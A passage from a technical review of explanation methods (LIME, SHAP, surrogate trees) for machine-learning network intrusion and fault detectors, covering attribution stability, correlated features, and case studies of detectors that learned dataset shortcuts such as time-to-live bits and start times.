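| CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
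| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

In the six settings where standard LIME had perfect repeatability, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. The abstract highlights this fall, but repeatability rose in the other six settings, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. Protocol-aware LIME was about equally repeatable in both groups. At an overlap of 0.58, roughly a quarter of the features on each list change from one run to the next. The audit does not explain why standard LIME repeated perfectly on exactly two datasets. Those runs may have reused a random seed, but this can't be checked because the audit does not report its seeds.

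The faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. Four of the five changes were from positive to negative. Standard LIME may have only looked faithful, but the result doesn't establish which version is closer to the truth, because the faithfulness test replaces features with averages without checking the rules and so may itself query impossible flows. The result does show that LIME's measured faithfulness depends on which rows it samples.

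LIME and SHAP also conflicted when they explained the same detector. For the neural network on NSL-KDD, the feature rankings from their standard versions had a correlation of −0.137, slightly below the zero expected from unrelated rankings. The average correlation was 0.37 among the protocol-aware configurations and 0.22 among the standard ones. Some of the agreement among the protocol-aware configurations comes from their design. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which explained the same network and chose their baselines by the same rule, had correlations above 0.9 on three datasets.

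Rules also changed how the neural network responded to an attack on the detector itself. At one attack strength, small changes to the features made the network misclassify 63.7% of the inputs it had classified correctly. After El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired the altered rows, the figure fell to 51.5%. They then measured how well attributions kept their direction after the attack and repair, where 1 means no change in direction. Averaged over attack strengths, protocol-aware DeepLIFT scored 0.45 against −0.02 for the standard version, and protocol-aware Integrated Gradients scored 0.41 against 0.21. Protocol-aware SHAP and LIME scored lower than their standard versions.

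The benefits for choosing features were also mixed. Removing 85% of the inputs based on protocol-aware SHAP rankings lowered F1 by a median of 0.68 percentage points, compared with 1.88 points when standard SHAP was used to remove 87%. Removing 84% based on protocol-aware LIME lowered F1 by 4.27 points. The protocol-aware versions are also slower. For the neural network, the average time per explanation rose from 92 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds for LIME and from 65 to 829 milliseconds for SHAP.

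Protocol-aware LIME changes both the sampling and the repair, so the audit cannot separate their effects. Protocol-aware Kernel SHAP also combines a new baseline with repair, and protocol-aware Integrated Gradients combines a new baseline with a path that avoids in-between values of yes/no features. Only the baseline changed for DeepLIFT and the other versions of SHAP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the probability that an explanation includes at least one rule-breaking query but did not measure it, so the audit does not show how often the standard methods queried impossible traffic.

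An input can satisfy the rules and still not be a real flow. Two packets of 60 bytes each with a total of one million bytes would pass the order rules, unless another rule linked the total to the packet count and the mean. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe two further checks, whether a row resembles observed traffic and whether actual packets could produce it, but they tested neither.

### How correlated features split or shift credit

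Correlation affects attributions even when no single value looks odd. Suppose packet count and byte count are always both high or both low, with half of all flows in each group. A detector scores the high flows 0.9 and the low flows 0.1. Its scores on real traffic would be the same whether it used packet count alone, byte count alone or the average of the two.

For a high flow, interventional SHAP gives packets 0.4 and bytes 0 if the detector uses packets alone. If the detector uses bytes alone, the two values swap. If it averages packets and bytes, each gets 0.2. All three explanations are faithful, but someone who sees a zero for bytes could wrongly conclude that byte counts contain no sign of the attack.

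Splitting attribution among correlated features can also push an important group down the ranking. If eight packet-length features equally share a total attribution of 0.4, each gets 0.05. An unrelated feature with 0.1 then ranks above all eight, although together they contributed four times as much.

Permutation importance, a global method, shuffles one feature's values across flows and measures how much worse the detector performs. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that it can underrate both features of a correlated pair, because the detector can still use one when the other is shuffled.

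### Explaining the detector or explaining the data

Conditional SHAP respects correlations. It fills in absent features only with values that occur alongside the known ones, so it never has to combine a SYN packet with UDP. To see the difference, suppose that of 100 background flows, 40 have neither T nor Y, 30 have only T and 30 have both. For the flow with both features, the attributions are:

| Detector | Interventional, T | Interventional, Y | Conditional, T | Conditional, Y |
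|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Conditional SHAP gives both detectors the same explanation because it uses only their scores for possible flows. This is a drawback in the example with packets and bytes. Knowing either count reveals the other, so conditional SHAP gives each 0.2 even if the detector ignores bytes.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe this as a choice between two purposes. For a linear model, the interventional attribution is

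φ(i) = β(i) × (x(i) − μ(i))

where β(i) is the feature's coefficient and μ(i) its average. An unused feature has a coefficient of zero and gets no credit. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and averaging zero, so the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, conditional SHAP gives them 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both approach 2.5, although one coefficient is still larger than the other.

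Chen and colleagues also showed the effect with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years and left body mass index out of its inputs. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference.

Interventional and conditional rankings each did better at one practical task. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional rankings, because conditional rankings can include features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. The researchers also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional rankings recovered more of those 40, because the trained model had used only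 some of the correlated genes and conditional rankings can credit the others too.

Someone checking a detector for flaws needs to know which features that particular model uses. Interventional SHAP is the natural choice for this, even though it queries the model on impossible traffic. Conditional SHAP suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements accompany an attack, but it requires a good estimate of how dozens of features vary together.

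Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which fills in features independently but discards rows outside the region where data occur. In their experiment with two correlated features, they counted how often each method ranked the irrelevant feature first:

| Method | Original model | Model altered outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0% | More than 50% |
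| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

Conditional SHAP ranked the irrelevant feature first for more than 30% of points even in the original model. ManifoldShap needs a second model to classify rows as realistic or unrealistic, and its attributions depend on that model's decision boundary.

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when features are structurally related. Network flow features often are, since total bytes equal the number of packets times the mean packet length.

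### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Subasi and colleagues tested how consistent explanations of intrusion detectors are on two datasets. The first contained 1.2 million flows from a 5G testbed, with 91 features. The second, UDPLag, contained 674,000 flows from a 2019 collection of denial-of-service attacks, with 77 features, and only 0.6% of its flows were normal. The researchers trained decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks, and ranked features with SHAP, permutation importance and the models' own importance scores or coefficients.

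On the 5G data, Seq and sTtl were the top two features in all three rankings for the decision trees, regardless of the random seed. Features could rank this consistently without describing the attack itself. sTtl is the time-to-live value of the sender's packets, which depends on the sender's operating system and on how many routers the packets have passed through, so it may identify the attacking machines instead of the attack. Seq appears to be the flow exporter's running record number.

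On UDPLag, three ranking methods, each run with two seeds, produced six different top features for the decision trees. SHAP's top features for the neural network also changed when Subasi and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of flows processed before each weight update), the share of data used for training and the algorithm that updates the weights. Standard performance measures moved by at most 0.1% under these changes.

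In the 5G data, 15 of the 91 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature, as did 30 of the 77 in UDPLag. Removing these features and retraining changed the rankings again. Some change was unavoidable because several of the removed features had ranked near the top. According to their description, Subasi and colleagues removed every strongly correlated feature instead of keeping one from each group, which could have removed useful information.

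They then introduced a test called cross-explanation, which takes the top three features from one explanation and trains a separate decision tree on those features alone. The features count as transferable if the new tree reaches a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95. This coefficient is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing, and it is harder to inflate on unbalanced data than accuracy. For example, a neural network trained on three UDPLag features had an accuracy of 99.8% but wrongly flagged 131 of 635 normal flows, and its coefficient was 0.87.

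Only one of five feature sets transferred on the 5G data, and four of eleven on UDPLag. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because a detector may need more than three features, and three top features that are near-copies contain little more information than one. The test does show that a list of top features is a poor basis for a smaller detector unless someone checks how well the features work together.

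Subasi and colleagues conclude that feature rankings have no tangible practical value for security experts, and they prefer simple trees to neural networks. Their experiments do not fully support that conclusion, because a new seed or training setting produces a new detector. If the new detector uses different features, a faithful explanation should change too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured this effect by comparing pairs of models that made the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8% had none in common.

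Intrusion detection researchers often claim that a feature is the main sign of an attack because it ranked first for one detector. The experiments undermine such claims. To support them, researchers would need to retrain the detector several times and report how often the feature stays near the top.

### When two explainers disagree

Most people who use several explanation methods will see them conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. The interviewees looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs, and nearly all thought raw values from different methods could not be compared. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how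 to resolve the conflict.

Some disagreements are differences in definition. *GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources, which are how methods handle interactions between features and how they handle correlated ones. Subasi and colleagues give an example in which even the word "important" is ambiguous:

score = 0.9 × (1 if traffic density exceeds 7, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × attack history

Crossing the density threshold changes the score by 0.9, so density looks far more important than attack history. But a method based on local gradients ranks attack history first, because the gradient for density is zero everywhere except at the threshold. Each ranking is correct under its own definition of importance.

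The same caution applies to treating one method's output as the correct answer. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME on CIC-IDS-2017 with a formal method that finds minimal sets of features responsible for a verdict. Average rank correlations with the formal method were 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, and the paper presents these figures as evidence that the formal method is more correct. However, a feature's share of a score is different from its membership in a minimal set, so a low correlation does not show that SHAP or LIME miscalculated the quantity it was designed to measure.

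Sarpong and Commey propose settling such differences before treating a disagreement as real. Their checks are the first three below, and the last two deal with problems specific to flow data:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same trained detector, the same output on the same scale, and the same features.
2. Give both methods the same baseline and compare how they fill in absent features. Baseline flows with the alert's own protocol avoid many impossible combinations.
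3. Increase the number of samples or steps until each explanation stops changing.
4. Save the altered rows and count how many break protocol or arithmetic rules. If repairing those rows changes the ranking, do not use it to explain the alert.
5. Add up the attributions of closely related features. Two methods that put different packet-length features first may agree that packet length matters.

If the methods still disagree, it is better to find an experiment for which they predict different results than to average their attribution scores, which would hide the conflict. For example, if LIME attributes an alert to packet rate and SHAP attributes it to packet length, a tester can slow the attack down in one recording and pad its packets in another, then see which change lowers the detector's score.

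No such experiment can settle how to divide credit between T and Y, because nobody can send a SYN packet without TCP. An analyst can still report that both detectors would have scored the same TCP flow 0.2 instead of 0.9 if it had no SYN packet.

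## Finding shortcuts in intrusion detectors

A detector trained on traffic from one testbed can score almost perfectly by recognising the testbed instead of the attacks. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) points out that a detector may simply learn a range of addresses if most attacks in its dataset come from one part of the network. Test data from the same testbed contains the same pattern, so a high test score does not reveal the shortcut. An explanation can help by listing features for a person to question.

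Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that such false patterns clearly affected 20% of them. They were more often unable to tell whether a paper was affected if its researchers had not tried to explain their model's decisions.

### A procedure for finding shortcuts

Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee, their program for extracting surrogate trees, to support this kind of search. Their method comes down to four steps, which also work with feature attributions:

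1. List the dominant features. Look especially for one or two features that separate a whole attack type from everything else.
2. Ask how the dataset could have produced them. Plot each feature's values for every class, then check the recorded packets and the documentation for differences in machines, operating systems, attack tools or recording methods.
3. Remove the suspicious features, retrain the detector and explain it again. If accuracy barely changes, other features carry the same information and may be shortcuts too.
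4. Test the original detector on changed but realistic traffic. Alter something that a real attacker or a different network could easily change, and make sure that the attack still works.

A single decisive feature is a reason to look for a shortcut but does not prove there is one. Jacobs and colleagues note that the problem may be easy enough to solve without machine learning. The second step therefore needs someone who knows the protocols and the dataset. Published audits can help. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, a critical review of CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, reports mistakes in running the attacks, computing the features, documenting the data and assigning the labels.

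### Heartbleed: a sensible rule and 1,000 missed attacks

Heartbleed is an attack on servers with a flaw in their encryption software. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but overstates its length. A vulnerable server sends a reply of the stated length, filled with data from its memory, which may include passwords. A security expert would therefore expect unusually large replies from the server.

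Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017 to distinguish 13 types of attack from normal traffic, and it correctly classified all three Heartbleed flows in the test data. The test data was a quarter of the dataset, which left about nine Heartbleed flows for training, and the researchers duplicated these to balance the classes.

The surrogate tree first tested whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes, and this test alone picked out every Heartbleed flow. That rule looked like real security knowledge, but the next two were obvious shortcuts. They identified password guessing against FTP and SSH servers by destination ports 21 and 22, which legitimate users also connect to.

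The researchers then removed the packet-size feature and found that another feature, the total time between the server's packets, separated Heartbleed almost as well. It did so because the attacker in the recording had kept the TCP connections open between heartbeat messages, which a real attacker has no need to do, and the flows therefore lasted unusually long.

For the final test, Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The total time between the server's packets fell sharply, while packet sizes stayed about the same. The forest labeled none of the new flows as Heartbleed.

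Anyone relying on the tree would have expected the forest to detect the shorter connections, since the replies were still large. The rule made sense to an expert and its reported fidelity was 0.99, but it did not describe how the forest treated these connections. This is probably because many features can separate nine similar flows from everything else. Each tree in a forest uses tests selected from random subsets of the features, so many of the trees probably relied on timing and outvoted those that used packet size.

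The experiment therefore exposed a flaw in the detector and another in its explanation. A designer who had read only the tree would probably have approved the Heartbleed rule.

### nPrintML: one shortcut after another

nPrint is a method that turns packet headers into individual bits. Each bit becomes a feature with the value 0 or 1, or −1 if the packet lacks that part of the header. The first five packets of a flow give 4,480 features, and nPrintML uses automated software to choose and train a model on them. On CIC-IDS-2017, Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its published F1 score of 0.999.

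The first splits in the surrogate tree used bits from the time-to-live field. The sender's operating system sets this number, often to 64 or 128, and every router that forwards the packet subtracts one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attackers were outside the network where the researchers recorded the traffic, and the normal users were inside it. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts at 64, while the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack came from Windows 8.1, which starts at 128.

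Binary arithmetic shows how little the detector needed:

| Starting value | Before the first router | After one router |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 01000000 | 00111111 |
| 128 | 10000000 | 01111111 |

The third bit changes from 0 to 1 at the first router, whichever value the packet started with, so it can separate outside machines from inside ones. Among packets that have crossed a router, the second bit separates Windows from Linux. These two bits are at the top of the tree, but neither has a lasting link to an attack, because an attacker could work from inside the network or use a different operating system.

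Removing the time-to-live bits did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues kept removing prominent features and retraining until only the bits for TCP options (optional settings in the packet header) were left. The F1 score was still 0.990, and the new trees still separated the classes with single bits. With thousands of features and little variety in the traffic, another bit nearly always happened to match the labels.

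To see how the original model would cope elsewhere, the researchers recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They took labels from Suricata, a signature-based detection system, and tested the model on roughly equal numbers of benign flows, denial-of-service (DoS) attempts and port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open ports:

| Type of flow | F1 | Recall | Precision |
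|---|---|---|---|
| Port scans | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.120 |
| DoS attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign flows | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.653 |
| Average of the three | 0.282 | 0.315 | 0.256 |

Labelling every flow benign would have given an average recall of 0.33, slightly better than the model's. Suricata may have missed some attacks and left them labelled benign, but that cannot explain why the model recognised none of the DoS attempts.

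A lower score on a new network doesn't show which shortcut failed, since the attacks, users and equipment all changed at once. The port scans provide more specific evidence. The tree indicated that the model recognised a scan by the absence of a second packet, which nPrint records as −1. Most scans in nPrint's version of the dataset consisted of a single packet. On the campus network, most scans had a second packet, sent by the attacker to reset the connection, and the model missed most of them.

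### Kitsune: an anomaly score that followed packet volume

Kitsune, the autoencoder-based anomaly detector, was trained without attack labels, so it could not learn a shortcut from them. A test recording can still make an anomaly detector look better than it is if the attack is far easier to detect than it would be in practice.

Kitsune's developers tested it on a two-hour recording of nine Internet-of-Things devices, in which Mirai malware became active after just over 70 minutes. Kitsune computes 23 statistics over each of five time windows, which gives 115 features. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree from Kitsune whose main tests used only packet counts, measured for each sender over windows of about a minute and about 1.5 seconds. During the attack, infected devices flooded the network with requests for other devices' addresses, and the packet rate rose to about six times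 its normal level.

Arp and colleagues had already shown that a much simpler detector could do the same job. They counted packets in a sliding window of 10 seconds and raised an alert whenever the count fell outside

Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in normal traffic. This one-feature detector performed about as well as Kitsune overall and better at low false-alarm rates. They also noticed that all normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began, which suggests that someone may have merged separate recordings.

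To test the tree's explanation, Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the infected devices' requests so that the traffic stayed below limits drawn from 10–50, 30–70 or 50–90 packets per second. Anomaly scores fell with the packet rate until they were within the range for normal traffic. Some normal packets received unusually high scores, possibly because the changes also affected features computed for them. Unlike the Heartbleed rule, the explanation correctly predicted how the detector would respond.

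Packet volume is a reasonable sign of a flood, so some detectors should keep it. But this recording does not show that Kitsune can recognise Mirai when it spreads slowly. Jacobs and colleagues add that their result does not rule out success on other attacks if the training data is representative.

### Ports and start times in a botnet detector

Nadeem and colleagues give designers a worked example using the CTU-13 dataset. It contains about 65 million normal flows and 1.5 million from virtual machines infected with botnet malware, which lets an attacker control them remotely. The researchers trained a boosted tree ensemble that achieved a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, the average of its accuracies on malicious and normal flows. Guessing would give 50%.

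SHAP showed that the detector relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The start time is a calendar date and time stored as a number, so future traffic will always have start times that the detector has never seen. The detector gave one benign flow a 65% probability of being malicious. When the researchers moved the flow's start time back four weeks, the detector gave it a 94% probability of being benign.

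The source port is usually an arbitrary number chosen by the operating system. The infected virtual machines in CTU-13 used only a small set of source ports, so a model could use the port to identify the machines. After the researchers removed the start time and the source port and retrained, balanced accuracy fell to 74.4%. The accuracy of a single decision tree fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above guessing.

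Nadeem and colleagues reasonably call the lower scores an improvement because the old ones depended on patterns that would not recur. But they measured both sets of scores on CTU-13, so they did not establish how well the revised detector works elsewhere. The revised detector could also still use the destination port. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues found that this feature alone could separate the classes in ten datasets, including CTU-13 and UNSW-NB15, with 70% to 100% accuracy.

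Two misclassified flows show why the second step of the procedure matters. SHAP attributed one false alarm mainly to a connection-state code of 54 and to the source having sent 186 bytes. An analyst can learn little from that attribution alone, but in the training data these values occurred almost only in malicious flows. In a missed attack, port 3389 lowered the score. Attackers often target the remote-desktop service that uses this port, but in CTU-13 mostly normal machines used the service.

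### Searching the data before training a detector

All these searches began with a trained detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, instead search the data directly for fields that predict the label too well. They studied 19 datasets for classifying encrypted traffic, including VPN, malware and app traffic. Their method, BiasSeeker, gives each packet field X a score for how much it reveals about the label Y:

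AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the field or label. The score is about 0 for an unrelated field and 1 for a perfect match.

A person then examines the highest-scoring fields. Wang and colleagues sort them into three categories:

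| Category | Examples | How the field can become a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | IP addresses, ports, server names | Each class uses particular machines or sites |
| Absolute counters | Sequence numbers, TCP timestamps | Packets from one session share similar large numbers |
| Environment fields | Time-to-live, window size, checksums | The values reflect the network or equipment |

A field's category suggests a remedy. For example, converting a timestamp to the time since the previous packet removes the session's arbitrary starting point but keeps useful timing information. Environment fields should be compared across networks. Wang and colleagues compared the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The divergence between the two connections was 2.36 for TCP window size, the amount of data a receiver can accept, and 0.06 for TCP packet length.

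They also checked how much two classifiers depended on the suspicious fields. The accuracies below are for NetMamba, a neural network that reads raw packet bytes:

| Dataset | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Random time-to-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 0.885 | 0.782 | 0.869 |
| SurfsharkVPN | 0.962 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
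| USTC-TFC2016 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| Ransomware | 0.391 | 0.255 | 0.361 |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, for both NetMamba and a decision tree. Wang and colleagues say that hiding server names also lowered accuracy, but in a third of their comparisons accuracy rose slightly. The effect of hiding time-to-live varied widely across datasets, so they advise against removing the same list of fields from every dataset.

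Scoring one field at a time can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. Suppose machine A attacks on Monday and machine B on Tuesday, and each sends an equal amount of normal traffic on the other day. Neither the machine nor the day alone predicts the label, so both score zero, but together they determine it. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim that every shortcut field must share some information with the label. Their scores also describe only the data, so they cannot show whether a particular detector uses a field. The method works best for screening data before anyone spends time training and explaining a detector.

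### Time-to-live in UNSW-NB15

The time-to-live field also appears in explanations of detectors trained on UNSW-NB15, where the feature for the sender's packets is called sttl. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines LIME with a global ranking of features, in which sttl came first with a weight of 0.2755. In a local explanation of one normal flow, sttl contributed 0.63, while the next two features listed contributed 0.13 and 0.12.

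Muhammad and colleagues suggest that such explanations can help security staff learn what characterises an attack. Whether an explanation that highlights sttl can do this depends on whether the feature reflects the attacks or only the machines in the testbed.

Time-to-live exists to stop packets from circulating forever, and an attacker can change it without changing the rest of the attack. This suggests that the feature's importance comes from the testbed. Some attackers deliberately set low values to map a network or confuse a detection system, but this would not explain why the feature matters so much across many kinds of attack.

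The dataset's history supports the same conclusion. Its traffic came from a commercial generator, so the values partly reflect how someone configured that generator. In CIC-IDS-2017, the same field revealed how the researchers had arranged their machines. D'hooge and colleagues' result with destination ports also suggests that UNSW-NB15 contains other easy ways to separate the classes.

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) describe problems of this kind as "smells", a software engineering term for signs of a likely design flaw that deserve investigation. The importance of sttl is one such sign, and on the available evidence it is more likely to come from the testbed than from the attacks.

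A direct test would be to rewrite the time-to-live values in the recorded attack packets to match those of normal traffic, export the flows again and run the detector. This would not change how most of the attacks work. A large fall in detection would show that the detector depended on the field. If detection stayed high, the next step would be to change other fields that identify the same machines. Until someone runs such a test, the high ranking of sttl is better evidence about the dataset than about how attackers behave.

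### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Start time is easy to recognise as a shortcut once SHAP ranks it near the top. The Heartbleed rule was harder to question because it matched what experts already believed. Jacobs and colleagues already had reason to suspect Kitsune's Mirai test when they examined it, because Arp and colleagues had criticised it. These examples don't show how often an explanation would alert someone who had no idea what to look for.

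Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn the mark instead of the real task. They then compared explanations of models that relied on a mark with those of models that did not.

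When the researchers knew about a visible mark and explained images that contained it, feature attributions usually highlighted it. Without such images, the explanations did not clearly reveal the problem. The methods had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Attributions also sometimes highlighted the hospital tag in models that did not use it, so an explanation could suggest a shortcut that the model had not learned.

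Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". These are the median answers for models that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
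| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but their median rating of 3 was still neutral. The typical participant rejected the model only after a warning and with a concept test, which measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user names. Users therefore need to know which concept to test.

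*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), argues that explanations can contain useful evidence that people fail to see. It replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each artificial mark, the researchers trained 100 image models that relied on the mark and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

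The score is the second classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Integrated Gradients, the score ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and from 0.99 to 1.00 on another. On the second set, it was at least 0.98 even for images that did not contain the mark and belonged to unaffected classes, although a person looking at those explanations would have seen nothing obviously wrong.

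This is a good reply to the claim that the explanations contain no information about the shortcut, but it answers the practical objection less well, because the second classifier had learned from dozens of models that relied on the same mark. To use the method on a network detector, a designer would first have to choose a possible shortcut, such as time-to-live, and train many detectors with and without it. Cardozo and colleagues did not show that their classifier could recognise a kind of shortcut it had not been trained on.

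Both studies used images, where a hospital tag is visible only in the images that contain it. Shortcuts are easier to look for in flow data because a feature such as start time is a named column in every flow. A designer can go through 80 columns and consider what each one reveals about the testbed, even before training a detector. The objection applies more strongly to raw packet bits, to combinations of features and to features that seem legitimate, such as packet length, whose values may identify a particular attack tool.

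### What finding no shortcut proves

Jacobs and colleagues stress that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a detector cannot be trusted, but that failing to find one does not prove the detector is sound. They found confirmed or possible problems in all seven published models they examined. They chose those models because the code and data were public, so the result is weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in general.

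A search for shortcuts can miss one because the explanation is unfaithful, because pruning removed the relevant path, or because the reader accepts a feature that sounds sensible. Testing on new data can also miss a shortcut if the new data shares the old data's flaw. For example, a shortcut based on the attack tool or the operating systems will still work on a second recording made with the same tool and systems.

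Passing the fourth step is better evidence, but only for the changes tested. If the forest had caught all 1,000 new Heartbleed flows, that would have shown that it could handle closed connections, but not whether it could catch an attacker who requested smaller replies. Anyone who reports finding no shortcut should therefore list the features they questioned, the ones they removed before retraining, and the changes they made to the traffic, so that others can see what remains untested.

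## Explaining fault detectors without mistaking symptoms for causes

Because a fault produces its symptoms, they can predict it even in data unlike the detector's training data, where a shortcut would fail. Symptoms therefore make good features for a detector, but treating a symptom leaves the fault in place. A feature attribution cannot separate symptoms from causes on its own, because it describes how a model computes its score, not how one piece of equipment affects another.

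### Detecting, naming and locating a fault

Musumeci and Tornatore distinguish the main tasks by the questions they answer. Detection asks whether there is a failure now, identification asks what caused it, and localisation asks where it is. An attribution contributes something different to each:

| Task | Detector's output | What an attribution can add | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Fault", or a score | Which readings raised the score | Why those readings changed |
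| Identification | A cause, such as "filter fault" | Which readings favoured this cause over the others | Whether the label is right |
| Localisation | A link or device | Which monitors' readings pointed to this location | Whether other kinds of fault would look the same |

When a detector names or locates a fault, its label is the diagnosis, and the attribution indicates which inputs the model relied on to produce that label. When a detector reports only that something is wrong, readers may mistake the attribution for a diagnosis.

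A label can also cover more faults than the model learned to recognise. Musumeci and Tornatore point out that researchers often train a localiser on a single type of failure, for example amplifiers on different links that all lose 3 decibels of gain. Such a model may fail to locate a bent fibre, or even a weaker amplifier fault, and explanations of the cases it was trained on would not show this.

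### An overheating laser

Suppose a fan breaks and a laser overheats. Its light weakens, and the bit error rate at the receiver rises. A detector that reads only the error rate raises an alert, and SHAP attributes the alert entirely to the error rate. This correctly describes the model, which has no other input. But the broken fan caused the high error rate, so replacing the receiver that reported it would not fix the fault.

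Adding the laser's temperature as an input doesn't necessarily help. If the error rate alone separates faulty from healthy periods in the training data, the trained detector may not use the temperature, and interventional SHAP then gives it zero credit. Conditional SHAP would give the temperature some credit because it rises with the error rate, but it would do the same for the number of retransmitted packets, which is another symptom.

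The underlying problem is that SHAP changes numbers in the detector's input, while a repair changes the equipment. Setting the error rate to a normal value in the input row stops the alert but leaves the laser hot, whereas cooling the laser also lowers the error rate.

A feature that could be a cause needs the same caution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cause-aware failure detection using an interpretable XGBoost for optical networks*, detected circuit board failures in optical equipment with F1 scores above 98%. XGBoost's three built-in importance measures gave inconsistent rankings, so the researchers used SHAP, which ranked average environment temperature first for one type of board and maximum temperature first for the other. They say this makes it possible to identify the causes of failures. Heat can damage a board, but a failing board might also give off extra heat, and the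 ranking would look the same either way.

### Six causes of microwave-link failure

The microwave-link study by Ayoub and colleagues is about identifying the causes of failures, so its labels are causes. Each example is a 45-minute window of three 15-minute slots, with the link unavailable for at least one second in the last slot. *On Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Failure Identification in Microwave Networks* (Ayoub, Musumeci and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference paper on the same windows, reports that two experts spent two weeks labelling all 2,513 by hand. The conference paper gives the size of the network as more than 10,000 links, but the later paper gives it as more than 225,000.

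The table shows the six causes, the F1 score of an XGBoost detector for each, and the usual repair as the later paper describes it:

| Cause | What happens | Windows | F1 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fading | Rain, snow or fog weakens the signal | 284 | 0.85 | Temporarily use a more robust signal format |
| Extra attenuation | An obstacle or misaligned antenna blocks power | 581 | 0.92 | Site visit |
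| Interference | Other transmissions overlap on the same frequency | 49 | 0.88 | Change frequency remotely |
| Low margin | Someone configured the link wrongly | 190 | 0.76 | Reconfigure remotely |
| Self-interference | Worn parts let the link's own signal reflect back | 187 | 0.98 | Site visit |
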